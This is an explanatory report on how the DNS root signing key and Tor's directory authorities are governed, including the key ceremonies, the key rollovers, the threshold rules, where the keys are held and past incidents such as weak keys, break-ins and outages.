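| Five operators in five countries, any three of whom can rebuild the key | 3, or 1 while the key is whole | 3 |

A facility in Geneva would keep the root key available if the United States closed its own sites. It would not stop the United States from using the copies it already had, and it would give Switzerland the chance to use one too. PTI would still be an American company, so an American court could try to order it to use or shut down its equipment abroad. People who fear a shutdown therefore have a better reason to support the Geneva facility than people who fear forgery. Michaelson's letter also argues, independently of either fear, that ICANN holds the key in trust for the whole world and should be seen to discuss where it is.

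The review team received eight submissions, and only Michaelson's raised the key's location. He wanted a review of whether the key should stay in one country. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) describes the subject as "practices related to the Hardware Security Module", rules it out of scope and says it will be passed on. In a draft of its final report, the team told Michaelson that the ICANN Board would decide which authority within ICANN should handle his comment, and that the report would not change. By July, the team's slides listed the request as "HSM security", which, like the earlier description, omits the question of location.

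The ruling on scope is open to dispute. According to ICANN's web page *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, the team's job includes asking whether the contract still meets customers' needs and whether to consider amendments, and the US-presence clause is part of that contract. But the review concerns PTI's service to the managers of top-level domains, and the root key matters to everyone whose resolver checks signatures. A small team reviewing PTI's performance may have been poorly suited to settle a question that affects so many people.

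On September 14, 2025, the ICANN Board approved the team's four recommendations, none of which concerns the location. In January 2026 a planning group gave all four the highest priority. ICANN has since started work on them and on "two comments" from the final report, but does not say which two. In its draft final report, the team passed only two out-of-scope comments to the Board, one about intellectual property and the other Michaelson's, so his is probably one of them. In describing this work, ICANN has not announced a public review of alternative locations like the one he asked for.

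### The case for keeping one operator in one country

The present arrangement has a good operating record. The review team identified no performance deficiencies and found that PTI works reliably and efficiently. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. Such an audit tests whether the operator followed its controls, which makes unnoticed carelessness less likely, but it cannot test how the operator would respond to a government order that overrode those controls.

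Having one operator also makes it clear that ICANN is responsible if a ceremony fails, and ICANN's contract with PTI lets it inspect PTI's premises and systems. Six operators in six countries could blame one another, and a dispute between their governments could leave the root without valid signatures. For a system the whole internet uses every day, that may be more dangerous than a government secretly using the key.

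Misuse would also leave evidence. Only the private key can produce a valid root key signature, so anyone who captured a forged list of keys could prove that someone had misused the key. Resolver operators around the world could then stop trusting it. A government that misused the key would risk the system's credibility, including for its own citizens and companies, to gain a capability it might lose the first time anyone discovered it. This deterrent is weaker against a narrow attack, because a forger could send false records to one network for one afternoon, and nobody else would see the signature unless someone there kept a copy.

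Cost is another argument, particularly against adding a facility. Under the current rules, a third site would need seven more crypto officers and at least ten staff appointments, though existing employees could travel to fill some of those roles. It would also need HSMs, safes, alarms and auditors. A third site would add another place from which to steal a complete key, so it would be a step backward for anyone worried only about theft or forgery.

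Moving would be easiest when IANA was already replacing the key and its equipment. According to the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff will generate the next root key and introduce six new HSMs on April 30, 2027.

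## The record of the DNS root key ceremonies since 2010

IANA held its first root key ceremony in Culpeper on June 16, 2010, and its sixty-third in the same facility on November 12, 2026. Going by the agendas in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* and *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the ceremonies have produced signatures for all 67 quarters from the third quarter of 2010 to the first quarter of 2027. Sixty-one ceremonies covered one quarter each, and two during the pandemic covered three each.

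Over those years staff have generated four root keys, which IANA names after years. Their dates come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

| Key | Generated | Signed the root zone | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 16, 2010 | July 15, 2010 to October 11, 2018 | Revoked and removed in 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | October 27, 2016 | October 11, 2018 to October 11, 2026 | Still valid, with revocation due on January 11, 2027 |
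| KSK-2023 | April 27, 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 26, 2024 | Since October 11, 2026 | In use |

### What sixteen years without a reported compromise can show

The unbroken quarterly record is good evidence that the arrangement is reliable, because nobody could have hidden a failure. After a failure, the last signatures would have expired within weeks, and resolvers that check signatures would have stopped accepting answers. IANA's sixteen consecutive clean audits also suggest that staff follow their procedures.

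No compromise of the key is publicly known, but its secrecy is hard to judge because a thief who copied the key and used it sparingly might leave no public trace. IANA replaced the first two keys in planned rollovers and abandoned the third because of its hardware. Verisign wrote in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that there was no urgent need to change the original key on cryptographic or security operations grounds, but Verisign is a party to the arrangement.

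Even if every theft came to light, sixteen years would be a short test. A key with an alarmingly high 5 percent chance of being stolen each year would still have a 44 percent chance of going sixteen years without a theft. A perfectly secure system would be only a little more than twice as likely to produce the same record. The record therefore can't confirm IANA's target of a less than one-in-a-million chance of collusion. No government is publicly known to have tried to force access to the key, so the record also gives no direct evidence of how the staff and officers would respond.

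### The safe that would not open

In February 2020, staff at El Segundo could not open a safe, and IANA postponed its fortieth ceremony. The Register (2020) reported that no hacker was involved. On Saturday, February 15, ICANN (2020) told a public mailing list that repairs were continuing and the ceremony could not start at 6 p.m. UTC, but that staff still hoped to hold it later that day. IANA's list of ceremonies dates it February 16.

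The threshold did not help here, because although a facility needs only three of its seven officers, it has just one safe for the HSMs and one for the officers' cards. If either safe stays shut, nobody can sign at that site. IANA had a second facility across the country in Culpeper, but the officers with keys to boxes in El Segundo had no keys to the boxes there, so moving the ceremony would have meant calling in a different group of officers.

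The delay did no visible harm, because the ceremony was for the quarter beginning on April 1. The present rule requires a ceremony to take place at least 33 days before its quarter begins, which would have given IANA another twelve days.

Staff now service the safes in sessions separate from the ceremonies. According to IANA, they serviced both safes at Culpeper on April 29, 2026, the day before the sixty-first ceremony, with a separate script and camera footage for each safe. It is unclear whether the 2020 failure led to this practice or to any change in the written rules. A session the day before gives staff some time to repair a faulty lock, though officers from abroad would usually have set out by then.

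### Ceremonies without the representatives

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23, 2020. Planning starts six months ahead, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and in February the organizers realized that the pandemic might interfere. Restrictions on movement soon made it impractical to bring the officers together.

In *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, IANA's Kim Davies (2020) announced a plan on April 14 to keep the ceremony's date but move it to El Segundo, where staff could reach the building, with only the minimum number of people attending. The plan still needed executive and board approval. IANA had discussed it with outsiders before the announcement, and in a later message, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies thanked members of a technical mailing list for their input into the approach.

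Staff still needed the officers' cards, which were locked in deposit boxes. They considered drilling three boxes open, but after the trouble with the safe in February they preferred to ask for the keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four officers sent theirs, one more than the threshold required. According to The Register, each officer wrapped the key in opaque material, presumably so that nobody could copy its shape, and put it in a tamper-evident bag. Staff left the bags sealed until the ceremony, when the officers could check over the video link that their keys were unchanged since they sent them. Employees then stood in for the four officers.

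This kept the root zone signed but weakened a safeguard against collusion. Slides by IANA (2020) from June of that year list the participation of non-staff as a way to minimize that risk, but in April everyone in the room had worked for ICANN or PTI. The representatives could refuse to send their keys and could watch for irregularities, but they could not physically stop anything once the bags had arrived. IANA's written emergency procedure now includes the same courier method, with drilling as the fallback.

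Staff signed for three quarters at once, through March 2021, to avoid repeating the exercise every three months (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). Verisign therefore had to create its zone signing keys for all three quarters in advance. If the last signature followed the usual pattern, it expired around April 10, 2021, almost a year after the ceremony. IANA's present policy normally allows no more than 180 days. The longer period spared people from traveling, but a forged list approved at that ceremony could have remained valid for about twice as long as usual.

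IANA used the same approach on February 11, 2021, when it signed for the remaining three quarters of that year. It went back to signing one quarter at a time in October. Wessels and Arends date the return of normal, in-person ceremonies to 2022, about two years after the exceptional arrangements began.

Spreading the officers across many countries had made this problem worse, because each had to travel to the United States to use a card, and a pandemic could keep most of them away at once, whatever their nationality. If they had held shares that could produce a threshold signature remotely, closed borders would have mattered much less.

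### How long the representatives serve

The forty people who have held the 21 positions since 2010 have served an average of about eight and a half years, counting current holders' time so far. IANA's agendas record five replacements between 2013 and 2017, none from November 2017 until May 2022, and thirteen between then and February 2025.

The agendas list the seat but not the reason, so they do not show which changes were deaths and which were resignations. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, because officers who wanted to leave in 2020 or 2021 would have had trouble handing over in person. By 2022 the original officers had also served for twelve years, a long time for an unpaid role with international travel.

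New crypto officers normally take over at a ceremony in their own facility. Ceremonies alternate between the two sites, so a seat can stay empty for about six months even when a successor is ready. The other six officers can still supply the three cards needed for a ceremony, so IANA can fill the vacancy at the next convenient date rather than fly people in specially.

Recovery key share holders can hand over their shares almost anywhere, but IANA has also used ceremonies for handovers. At the ceremony on April 25, 2024, it replaced two of the seven holders and reissued the holders' cards. The crypto officers' cards also need renewal, and IANA reissued them at ceremonies in May 2022 and February 2023.

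### The key that IANA abandoned

IANA had meant to replace KSK-2017 much sooner. According to *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, slides by ICANN's Roy Arends (2026), preparations were supposed to begin in 2020 for a change in 2021. Arends attributes the first delay to the representatives' inability to travel, and the pandemic ruled out 2021 as well.

Staff finally generated a replacement, KSK-2023, on April 27, 2023, and loaded a copy at the second facility on July 19. But the HSMs in use had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. Wessels and Arends explain that a key generated then would have outlived the hardware's supported lifetime. The operator switched to HSMs from a different vendor and generated KSK-2024 on April 26, 2024, to replace the abandoned key.

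One manufacturer's product cycle affected two facilities on opposite coasts, without any HSM having to break down, because both used its equipment. More custodians or a higher threshold would not have helped. IANA lost a year between generating KSK-2023 and its replacement, but no resolver depended on KSK-2023 because it had never signed the root zone.

A root key can outlast a generation of hardware. KSK-2017 was nearly ten years old when it stopped signing. IANA now aims to change the key every three years. After each rollover, it plans to generate the next key and publish it for about two years before use. A key that signs from 2029 to 2032 would therefore need suitable hardware from around 2027 until at least 2032.

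Publishing the next key early also means that most resolvers would already trust it if IANA suddenly had to stop using the current one. This would help if somebody found a way to break the current key, but less if thieves emptied a safe, because IANA keeps both keys in the same two facilities.

### The first rollover

*Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts the root key's nominal lifetime at five years. The first key was used for signing for more than eight years. IANA generated its successor in October 2016 and loaded a copy at El Segundo in February 2017. The switch to the new key was planned for October 11, 2017.

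The hard part of a rollover is getting the new public key to resolvers that the operator doesn't own and can't fully identify. Many resolvers update automatically. They check the root zone's list of keys, which is signed with the old key, and trust a new key after finding it there consistently for 30 days. Others depend on software updates or on someone editing a file. A resolver that doesn't have the new key will reject the root's signatures when the old key stops signing.

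In 2017 Verisign and ICANN had a new way to check which resolvers were ready for the root key change. Some resolvers had begun sending the root servers signals that identified the root keys they trusted. Several appeared to have only the old key, but the data were confusing. Wessels and Arends recall signals naming keys that the root had never used, and contradictory reports that might have come from several machines sharing an address. ICANN postponed the change in late September, less than two weeks before it was due.

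Postponing was easy because the design allowed for it. Verisign kept publishing the root zone in its existing configuration for another quarter. It supported the decision and described the signals as a "known lower-bound of potential breakage". ICANN and Verisign used the extra year to contact resolver operators and software developers who had not added the new key. The ICANN Board approved the new date in September 2018, and the change took place at 4 p.m. UTC on October 11, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018).

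Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported no sign that a significant number of users had suffered lasting effects. The problems were far below the level at which ICANN would have considered returning to the old key. The extra year of outreach may have prevented a larger failure, or the danger may always have been smaller than the signals suggested.

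IANA revoked the old key, KSK-2010, on January 11, 2019, and removed it from the root zone on March 22. Staff deleted the private key at one facility in May and at the other in August, destroying two old HSMs at each. But in July 2026, about 3.5 percent of the resolvers that reported their trusted keys still listed KSK-2010. If someone had secretly copied the key before its destruction, any resolvers that do still trust it might accept forgeries more than seven years after its revocation.

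### The second rollover

KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on January 11, 2025, and resolvers with automatic updates should have begun to trust it on February 10. The share of signaling resolvers that had the key rose sharply then. Wessels and Arends found that adoption followed nearly the same curve as in the first rollover, apart from a temporary dip in the earlier data. In both rollovers, more than 95 percent of signaling resolvers had the new key after about 500 days, though far fewer resolvers were sending signals in 2018.

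Up to 5 percent of resolvers still lacked the new key in late spring 2026. Some needed manual action. PowerDNS Recursor, for instance, does not use the automatic method, so Arends listed the versions that came with the new key to let operators check their own.

IANA switched to the new key, KSK-2024, on October 11, 2026, at 2 p.m. UTC. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on internet domains, reports that on Monday morning, October 12, the newsletter's own query returned a list of keys signed with KSK-2024, and the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare were validating answers. Google was still serving a stored copy of the list signed with the old key. Resolvers may keep such copies for up to two days, so some failures could appear late.

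There were isolated faults. An administrator of mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older reported that the servers had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday and that email had stopped going through. The owner of an ASUS router found that its built-in software recognized only the old key. By Tuesday morning, nobody on the main mailing list for DNS operators had reported a problem with the change.

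On October 15 ICANN announced that the rollover had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a summary by Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected, was assessing whether the rollover was responsible, and would continue to monitor the situation. These early accounts suggest that the change succeeded with some local failures, but nobody has published a count of the systems that failed, and people whose home routers stopped working may never learn why.

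At the November ceremony, staff prepared signatures for the next step in the rollover, revoking KSK-2017 on January 11, 2027. Judging by the names of the log files, they also signed alternative sets that would let IANA delay the revocation or back out of the change. IANA expects to remove the old key from the root zone on March 22.

Changing the signing algorithm will take longer still. KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 both use RSA, and ICANN wants to move to a newer algorithm, ECDSA. According to Domain Brief, ICANN put a proposal out for discussion in February 2026 and intends to carry it out unchanged, generating an ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029. Arends notes that Verisign must change its zone signing key at the same time, and that the combined signatures would make many replies too large to send in the usual way. Even without delays, the change would finish about three years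 after the proposal, and the two rollovers so far missed their original dates by one year and five years.

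## How Tor's directory authorities agree on one signed list

The Tor network has nine servers called directory authorities. Every hour, each one signs the same document with its own key, and Tor's software accepts the document if more than half of them have signed it. Unlike the DNS root, Tor doesn't depend on a single key that volunteers help to unlock, and nobody has to travel to a ceremony for the signing.

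Tor conceals who is communicating with whom on the internet. Volunteers run thousands of servers called relays. A user's Tor software, called the client, sends traffic along a path of relays, usually three. The first relay can see the user's address, and the last can see the website. The Tor Project's *Tell me about all the keys Tor uses* explains that no single relay on the path can link the two. But if one party runs both the first and the last relay, it can match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out.

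The client therefore needs a trustworthy list of relays and their public keys. Anyone who controlled the list could fill it with their own relays. They could also send one user a unique list, then identify that user's traffic by the relays it passes through. So the authorities have to agree on one list for everybody, called the consensus.

In early versions of Tor, clients trusted the most recent list that any authority had signed, so one dishonest authority could give them a false picture of the whole network. The Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3* points out that adding authorities would have made this system less secure, as with any secret that one of n holders can use alone. In the next version, clients downloaded each authority's opinion and counted the opinions themselves. Two clients could end up with different sets of opinions, so in the present version the authorities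 do the counting.

### One round of voting

Before a round, each authority forms its own view of the network. Relays upload signed descriptions of themselves, and the authority tests whether it can connect to each relay. It also assigns flags, which clients use to determine what a relay is suitable for. *Directory Authorities by Network Health*, a monitoring page on nothingtohide.nl, showed that on October 17, 2026, all nine authorities required a weighted uptime of at least 98 percent and at least eight days on record before flagging a relay as a guard, suitable for the first position on a path. Seven of the nine also measured relay speed.

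The Tor Project's current directory specification sets the order of events but leaves some timings adjustable. The table shows the steps for a list that takes effect at 1 p.m., using the default five-minute periods given in the Tor Project's *Exchanging votes*.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:50 p.m. | Each authority sends its signed vote to all the others |
| 12:52:30 p.m. | Authorities fetch any votes they are missing and start refusing late ones |
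| 12:55 p.m. | Each authority computes the result, signs it and sends out its signature |
| 12:57:30 p.m. | Authorities fetch any signatures they are missing |
| 1 p.m. | The list takes effect, and relays that store copies for clients download it |
| 2 p.m. | The next list takes effect, and clients start to download the 1 p.m. list from the stored copies |
| 4 p.m. | The 1 p.m. list expires |
| 4 p.m. the next day | Clients stop using the 1 p.m. list even if they have no newer one |

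The expiry time in the table follows from a rule that at least three lists must be valid at any moment, so each hourly list must last at least three hours. Authorities refuse late votes because a vote that reached only some of them would make them compute different lists.

The Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes* gives the rules for combining the votes. A relay is listed if more than half of all the authorities voted for it, so it needs five votes even in an hour when only six take part. It gets a flag if more than half of the authorities that vote on that flag agree. Its listed speed, which affects how often clients choose it, is the median of the measurements if at least three authorities measured it.

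Authorities that apply these rules to the same votes should all produce exactly the same list, so they don't need to send it to each other. The Tor Project's *Exchanging detached signatures* has them exchange only their signatures. A client that knows nine authorities accepts the list if it has valid signatures from at least five of them.

If fewer than five sign, there is no new list, but Tor keeps working for a while. In the timetable above, a client with the 1 p.m. list could keep using it for 26 hours after the next list failed to appear. Anyone trying to stop the network by blocking signatures would have to block them for about a day, which gives the operators time to respond.

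A list needs five signatures, but fewer than five dishonest authorities can distort some of its contents. Suppose all seven measuring authorities report on one relay. If six honest ones report speeds of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and a dishonest one reports 90, the median is 13. But if four dishonest ones report 90 and the three honest ones report 10, 11 and 12, the median is 90. The honest authorities would then correctly compute a list from votes that included false speeds and sign it, and the relay would be sent far too much traffic.

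Even fewer authorities can decide a flag that few of them vote on. In 2016, five authorities voted on BadExit, which marks relays that clients should not use as the last on a path, so three could have decided it.

Outsiders can look for this kind of manipulation because the votes are public. nothingtohide.nl extracted the authorities' thresholds for the Stable flag, which marks relays that rarely fail. Eight authorities required 6.1 to 9.5 days between failures, while moria1 required over 10,000. This was probably a quirk, since moria1 was running a development version of Tor, and a relay with seven days between failures qualifies anyway. One authority with a strange threshold can't decide who gets the flag, but four that submitted slightly inflated speeds might be hard to tell from honest ones.

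### Two keys for each authority

Each authority has a long-term identity key and a signing key that, under the specification, lasts three to twelve months. The signing key is on the server and signs a vote and a list every hour. The identity key signs only a certificate for the signing key. The DNS root zone divides the work between its two keys in much the same way.

The Tor Project's *TOR-GENCERT(1)*, the manual for the program that makes the certificates, tells operators in capital letters not to copy the identity key to the server. Earlier versions of the protocol required operators to keep identity keys unencrypted in memory on machines connected to the internet. The manual calls for "a secure location" but does not require witnesses or cameras, so outsiders have to rely on each operator's own account of how they protect the key.

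A thief who copies an authority's signing key can forge its signature until the certificate expires, and one who gets its identity key can certify new signing keys until Tor's software stops recognizing the authority. Either way, the thief still needs four more authorities' signatures to forge the signed list. Mathewson (2008), in *Mass authority migration with legacy keys*, calls the remedy for a single stolen identity key obvious: remove the authority from the list of authorities, then add it back with a new key, as a new authority would be. This works as long as fewer than half of the keys are compromised.

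Each authority holds a complete key of its own, not a share of a divided secret, and its power depends on how many others sign the same document. Unlike Shamir's scheme, this needs no dealer to distribute shares and no step to reconstruct a secret, and an operator can replace a key without issuing new shares to the other eight. The finished list also shows which authorities signed it.

The disadvantage is that only the client's software enforces the threshold, by rejecting any list with fewer than five signatures, whereas in Shamir's method the mathematics enforces it. Tor's method also works only for approving things, since counting signatures can't keep a file confidential.

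The software also determines whose signatures count, because the authorities' addresses and keys are written into it. A post in the mailing-list thread *Questions about Directory Authority Servers* notes that a US-based corporation controls the source code. If the Tor Project released an update with nine new keys, clients that installed it would ignore the existing authorities. The change would be visible in the public code, and someone able to slip malicious code into an update could spy on users more directly than by replacing the keys. Still, one organization in one country can bypass the threshold if users install its update.

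### Where the nine authorities are

The table's hosts and countries come from nothingtohide.nl's page of October 17, 2026, and the operators come from the contact details in the same site's *View Flag Details*, dated May 13.

| Authority | Operator | Network that hosts the server | Server country |
|---|---|---|---|
| bastet | stefani | Riseup Networks | United States |
| faravahar | Sina Rabbani | Hurricane Electric | United States |
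| moria1 | Roger Dingledine | Listed only as AS3 | United States |
| dannenberg | Andreas Lehner | Chaos Computer Club | Germany |
| gabelmoo | Sebastian Hahn | DFN, the German research network | Germany |
| dizum | sabotage.net | Sabotage LLC | Netherlands |
| maatuska | Linus Nordberg | DFRI, a Swedish digital rights association | Sweden |
| tor26 | Peter Palfrader | conova | Austria |
| longclaw | Riseup Networks | Koumbit | Canada |

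A tenth authority, Serge, is also in the United States but doesn't vote. It handles bridges, which are relays that Tor leaves off the public list so that censors can't easily block them.

The United States has three of the nine servers and Germany has two. Together they have exactly the five needed to sign a list, which is also the number needed to block one. No other pair of countries has enough. Without each other, the United States would need two other countries and Germany would need three.

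A pair of countries would need fewer servers to control the median speed measurement. Seven authorities measure speed: three in the United States, two in Germany, and one each in Austria and Canada. Controlling the median takes four, and the United States and any one of the other countries would together have at least that many.

The United States matters more when the authorities are grouped by organization. Riseup, a collective that provides online services to activists, hosts bastet on its own network in the United States and runs longclaw on another company's network in Canada. If an American order to Riseup reached both, the United States would have four signatures and could get a fifth from any one of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden or Austria.

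Counting by the operators' countries of residence could give a number higher than two, or just one if five of the operators live in the same country, but the public listings don't include residence. Residence matters most for the identity keys. Police who seize a server get the signing key, but the identity key is stored elsewhere if the operator has followed the manual. A court with power over the operator could demand the identity key even if the server is abroad.

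The authorities' operating systems vary less than their countries. In May, eight of the nine voting authorities ran Linux, and dannenberg ran FreeBSD. A serious enough flaw in Linux could therefore expose more than five signing keys at once, wherever the servers were. All nine also run Tor's own software.

### How operators join and leave

Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, wrote the first guidelines for choosing operators in March 2006. In *Policy for new Tor dirservers*, he said they had to stay loose because "we're making it up as we go" (Dingledine, 2006). The Tor Project later asked for a reliable server and an operator whom many people considered trustworthy, preferably one Dingledine knew. It accepted that some authorities would share a country or an operating system, as long as no such group approached half of the total. The three American servers pass that test, but the eight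 that run Linux would fail it. The test also doesn't account for two governments acting together.

The same document told operators to fight any request to tamper with the server as far as they could, whether or not the requester had legal authority. If they lost, they were to shut the server down and tell the Tor Project. This policy gives up availability to prevent forgery. If all three American operators shut down, the other six could still sign a list with one signature to spare. If the German operators shut down too, only four would remain, too few to sign a new list.

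Under the Tor Project's current policy, *Directory authority expectations*, the authorities decide as a group whom to add or remove. Tor Project employees and board members may make up only a small minority of operators, because the organization should not be able to identify Tor's users. The policy sets no numerical limit and no voting procedure. If the operators lose the community's trust, the developers or users can replace them.

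Removing even one authority takes careful planning, as the removal of one called urras showed in July 2016. There were nine authorities then too. Any that dropped urras from its settings would ignore urras's vote and so compute a different document from those that still counted it, and signatures on two different documents can't be added together. The steps in the plan by Dingledine (2016), in *Plan for dropping urras*, kept at least five authorities on the same document throughout:

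1. Dizum, faravahar and dannenberg dropped urras whenever convenient. The other six, including urras itself, could still sign the old version.
2. Moria1, gabelmoo and longclaw dropped urras within the same hour, which put six authorities on the new version.
3. Maatuska and tor26 followed in their own time.

In the second step, most clients would have counted only five of the six signatures, the minimum they would accept, because they did not yet recognize a new key that dannenberg was using. If the three operators had made the change on different days, at some point four authorities would have been on the old version and five, including dannenberg, on the new. Most clients would then have counted only four signatures for each version and rejected both.

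Differences in software added another risk. Authorities combine votes using the newest method that more than two-thirds of those voting support. Only four of the nine supported the newest one. With six voting, four is exactly two-thirds, so they would use an older method that everyone supported. But if only those four and one other had voted, they would have had to use the newest method, and only four authorities could have computed and signed the result. Dingledine asked the other operators not to upgrade until the removal was over.

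### The argument over a small group

The removal of urras also drew complaints about secrecy. In *Remove urras from default_authorities*, a commenter using the name cypherpunks asked whether the authorities voted on such changes or Dingledine made them on his own, and why the discussion was private. A request in the Tor Project's *Agree and Prepare Formal Procedure to Add/Remove DirAuths* suggested a three-day vote by signed email with a quorum of seven and some community input. The current policy specifies who decides, but outsiders still can't check how a particular decision was made.

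Others object to where the authorities are located. In June 2020 a relay operator in Brazil pointed out that all of them were in North America and Europe and offered to run one in South America. Dingledine (2020), in *Authority Nodes*, replied that an ordinary exit relay would be more useful. He wrote that each additional authority made coordination harder, especially when the operators had to remove misbehaving relays quickly, and that a new one would need to sustain at least 200 megabits per second. He advised the volunteer to join the community, get to know its members and see where that led. Six years later, all nine authorities are still in North America and Europe.

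The Tor Project argues that the group of operators should stay at around ten, large enough to survive individual failures but small enough to coordinate. The operators sometimes have to respond quickly to attacks, and they share some details only privately so that attackers can't learn how they detect bad relays. Someone who wanted to infiltrate the group would have to earn its trust over years. But a government that wanted to pressure the operators could find most of their names on a public website, and people who already know one another may tend to choose new members from the same circles.

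Spreading the existing authorities across more countries is easier to justify than adding new ones. A tenth authority, in Brazil, would raise the number of signatures needed from five to six, so the authorities in the United States and Germany could no longer sign a list without one from a third country. They could still block a list by withholding their five signatures, since only five would remain. Moving one of the three American servers to Brazil would do better. The United States and Germany would then have two servers each and five other countries would have one each, so signing or blocking a list would take authorities from at least three countries, and the number of operators to coordinate would stay at nine. However, if the operator of the relocated server stayed in the United States, an American court could still demand the identity key.

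## Attacks, compromises and outages at Tor's directory authorities

There is no public record of anyone forging Tor's signed list of relays. But flaws, break-ins and floods of traffic have several times weakened some of the authorities or taken them offline. In 2008, a single software flaw affected just one key fewer than a majority of the authorities' keys.

| Date | Incident | Authorities affected | Needed to sign a list |
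|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Weak keys from a faulty Debian package | At least 3 of 6 | 4 |
| January 2010 | Break-in at two authorities' servers | 2 of 7 | 4 |
| December 2014 | Warning of a possible seizure | 0 of 9 | 5 |
| January 2021 | Flood of requests | Enough to stop new lists for several hours | 5 |
| November 2022 | Break-in at moria1 | 1 of 9 | 5 |
| July 2026 | Missing votes | 2 of 9, and 3 of 9 in two separate hours | 5 |

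### Weak keys from one software package

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had modified its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL in a way that left very little randomness in the private keys it generated, so an attacker could find a key by trying all the possibilities. On May 13, 2008, the day Debian announced the flaw, the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* (2008) reported that at least three of the six authorities had weak identity keys. The Tor Project called this "uncomfortably close" to a majority. An attacker who worked out all three keys would have needed only one more to sign a false list.

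The weak keys belonged to tor26, gabelmoo and moria1, according to the Tor Project's *Tor 0.2.0.26-rc is out* (2008). All three had been generated with flawed versions of OpenSSL. The other three authorities' keys were safe because their operators had used versions without the flaw. Counting countries would not reveal this shared weakness, because the three affected servers are now in Austria, Germany and the United States.

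The timing also limited the damage, because only a development series of Tor used these keys. The Tor Project believed that the keys for the older series were sound. But the flaw also affected relays, and arma (2008) estimated in *The Debian OpenSSL flaw* that perhaps 300 of the 1,500 to 2,000 relays then running had weak keys.

Three of the six authorities needed new keys, but clients that had not been updated accepted only the six old keys and needed four valid signatures. If the three operators had switched at once, those clients would have recognized only three signatures and rejected every list. The three authorities instead signed with both their old and new keys for about seven weeks. Dingledine (2008), in *Tor security advisory*, announced the end of this period on June 30, and the old clients stopped working. Until then, those clients had still accepted signatures from three guessable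 keys.

The authorities remain exposed to this kind of failure. On October 17, 2026, nothingtohide.nl showed five of the nine, each in a different country, running the same Tor release, 0.4.9.14. Putting off an update avoids its new flaws but leaves the old ones in place. In November 2025, an automatic public warning from the Tor Project (2025) named three authorities with outdated software.

### Break-ins

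In early January 2010 the Tor Project discovered that attackers had broken into moria1 and gabelmoo, two of the seven authorities at the time, and into a new server for network statistics. The attackers used the machines to attack other targets. The Tor Project concluded that they wanted bandwidth and processing power and had not realized what they had broken into. With two authorities, the attackers were still two short of the four needed to sign a list.

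The operators kept their long-term identity keys elsewhere, so the attackers probably never had them. The signing keys were a bigger worry because moria1's was valid until April 12 and gabelmoo's until May 4, which the Tor Project (2010) called "a pretty big window". To stop clients from trusting the old signing keys, the operators made new identity keys, and by January 20 the Tor Project had released software that recognized the new ones. It already had a way to do this because of the Debian flaw. Older clients could still recognize the other five authorities, one more than they needed.

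The machine that ran moria1 also held Tor's source code. This was arguably the most dangerous part of the break-in, because anyone who altered the code without being caught could have bypassed the threshold. The Tor Project took the code offline, compared it with other copies, found no changes and then moved it to different servers. One of the two code repositories also links each version to the previous one by a hash, so an update would have revealed any tampering. The Tor Project did not say how the attackers had got into all three machines, so it is hard to tell whether they exploited one shared weakness or several.

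Someone broke into moria1 again in early November 2022. Its operator, Dingledine, thought this was an ordinary automated attack and that the attackers never knew they had reached a directory authority, according to his message quoted in *upcoming directory authority changes* (Kuijsten, 2022). With one authority out of nine, they were four short of a majority. Dingledine replaced the keys as a precaution, and the new ones came out in a release on December 6.

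The release notes did not mention the attack. Goulet (2022), in *RELEASE 0.4.5.15 and 0.4.7.12*, explained that the keys were more than a decade old and that changing them periodically was good practice. Dingledine (2022), in *dirauth*, the note attached to the code change, also gave "a known potential compromise" as a reason. Dingledine described the break-in on a public mailing list as well.

In the same discussion, Dingledine (2022) questioned the value of separating offline identity keys from online signing keys. He wrote that the separation never quite matched the security problems that came up in practice, but made Tor harder to design and run. The two break-ins partly support him, since the operators replaced the identity keys both times. The separation would matter more if a thief copied a signing key and nobody noticed, because the key would still stop working within a year.

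In both cases the attackers controlled too few authorities to sign a list and apparently had no interest in doing so. The operators' quick response removed any later value the stolen keys might have had. Neither incident showed what would happen if a capable attacker deliberately attacked several authorities.

### A seizure that did not happen

On December 19, 2014, Dingledine, posting as arma, warned in *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network* (2014) that somebody might seize directory authorities within the next few days. He gave no details about the suspected party to protect the source. The Tor Project had first planned to keep quiet and hope nothing happened, but decided that a public warning was safer.

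Dingledine explained in replies to readers that seizing the authorities would reveal nothing about users' past activity, because the authorities do not know what individual users do. But someone who extracted five unexpired signing keys could invent a false network and try to lure users into it. The operators had recently taken steps that they hoped would make it hard to extract a key even from a seized computer. If they lost even one authority, the Tor Project would probably publish a release that stopped trusting it, so that nobody could collect five keys one at a time. The keys' expiration dates would also limit how long anyone had to collect them.

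These measures protect against a government that seizes one server and then looks for more. They would be less effective against a coordinated raid on five servers in one day, because users would need time to install the new release. The only remaining obstacles would be extracting the keys and coordinating the raid across borders.

In response to the warning, a relay operator, White (2014), in *Possible upcoming attempts to disable the Tor network*, doubted that Russia could do much to Tor without help from other countries, given where the authorities were. This argument is convincing for a state that hosts no authorities, but less so for the United States, which could now reach a majority of them with only Germany's help.

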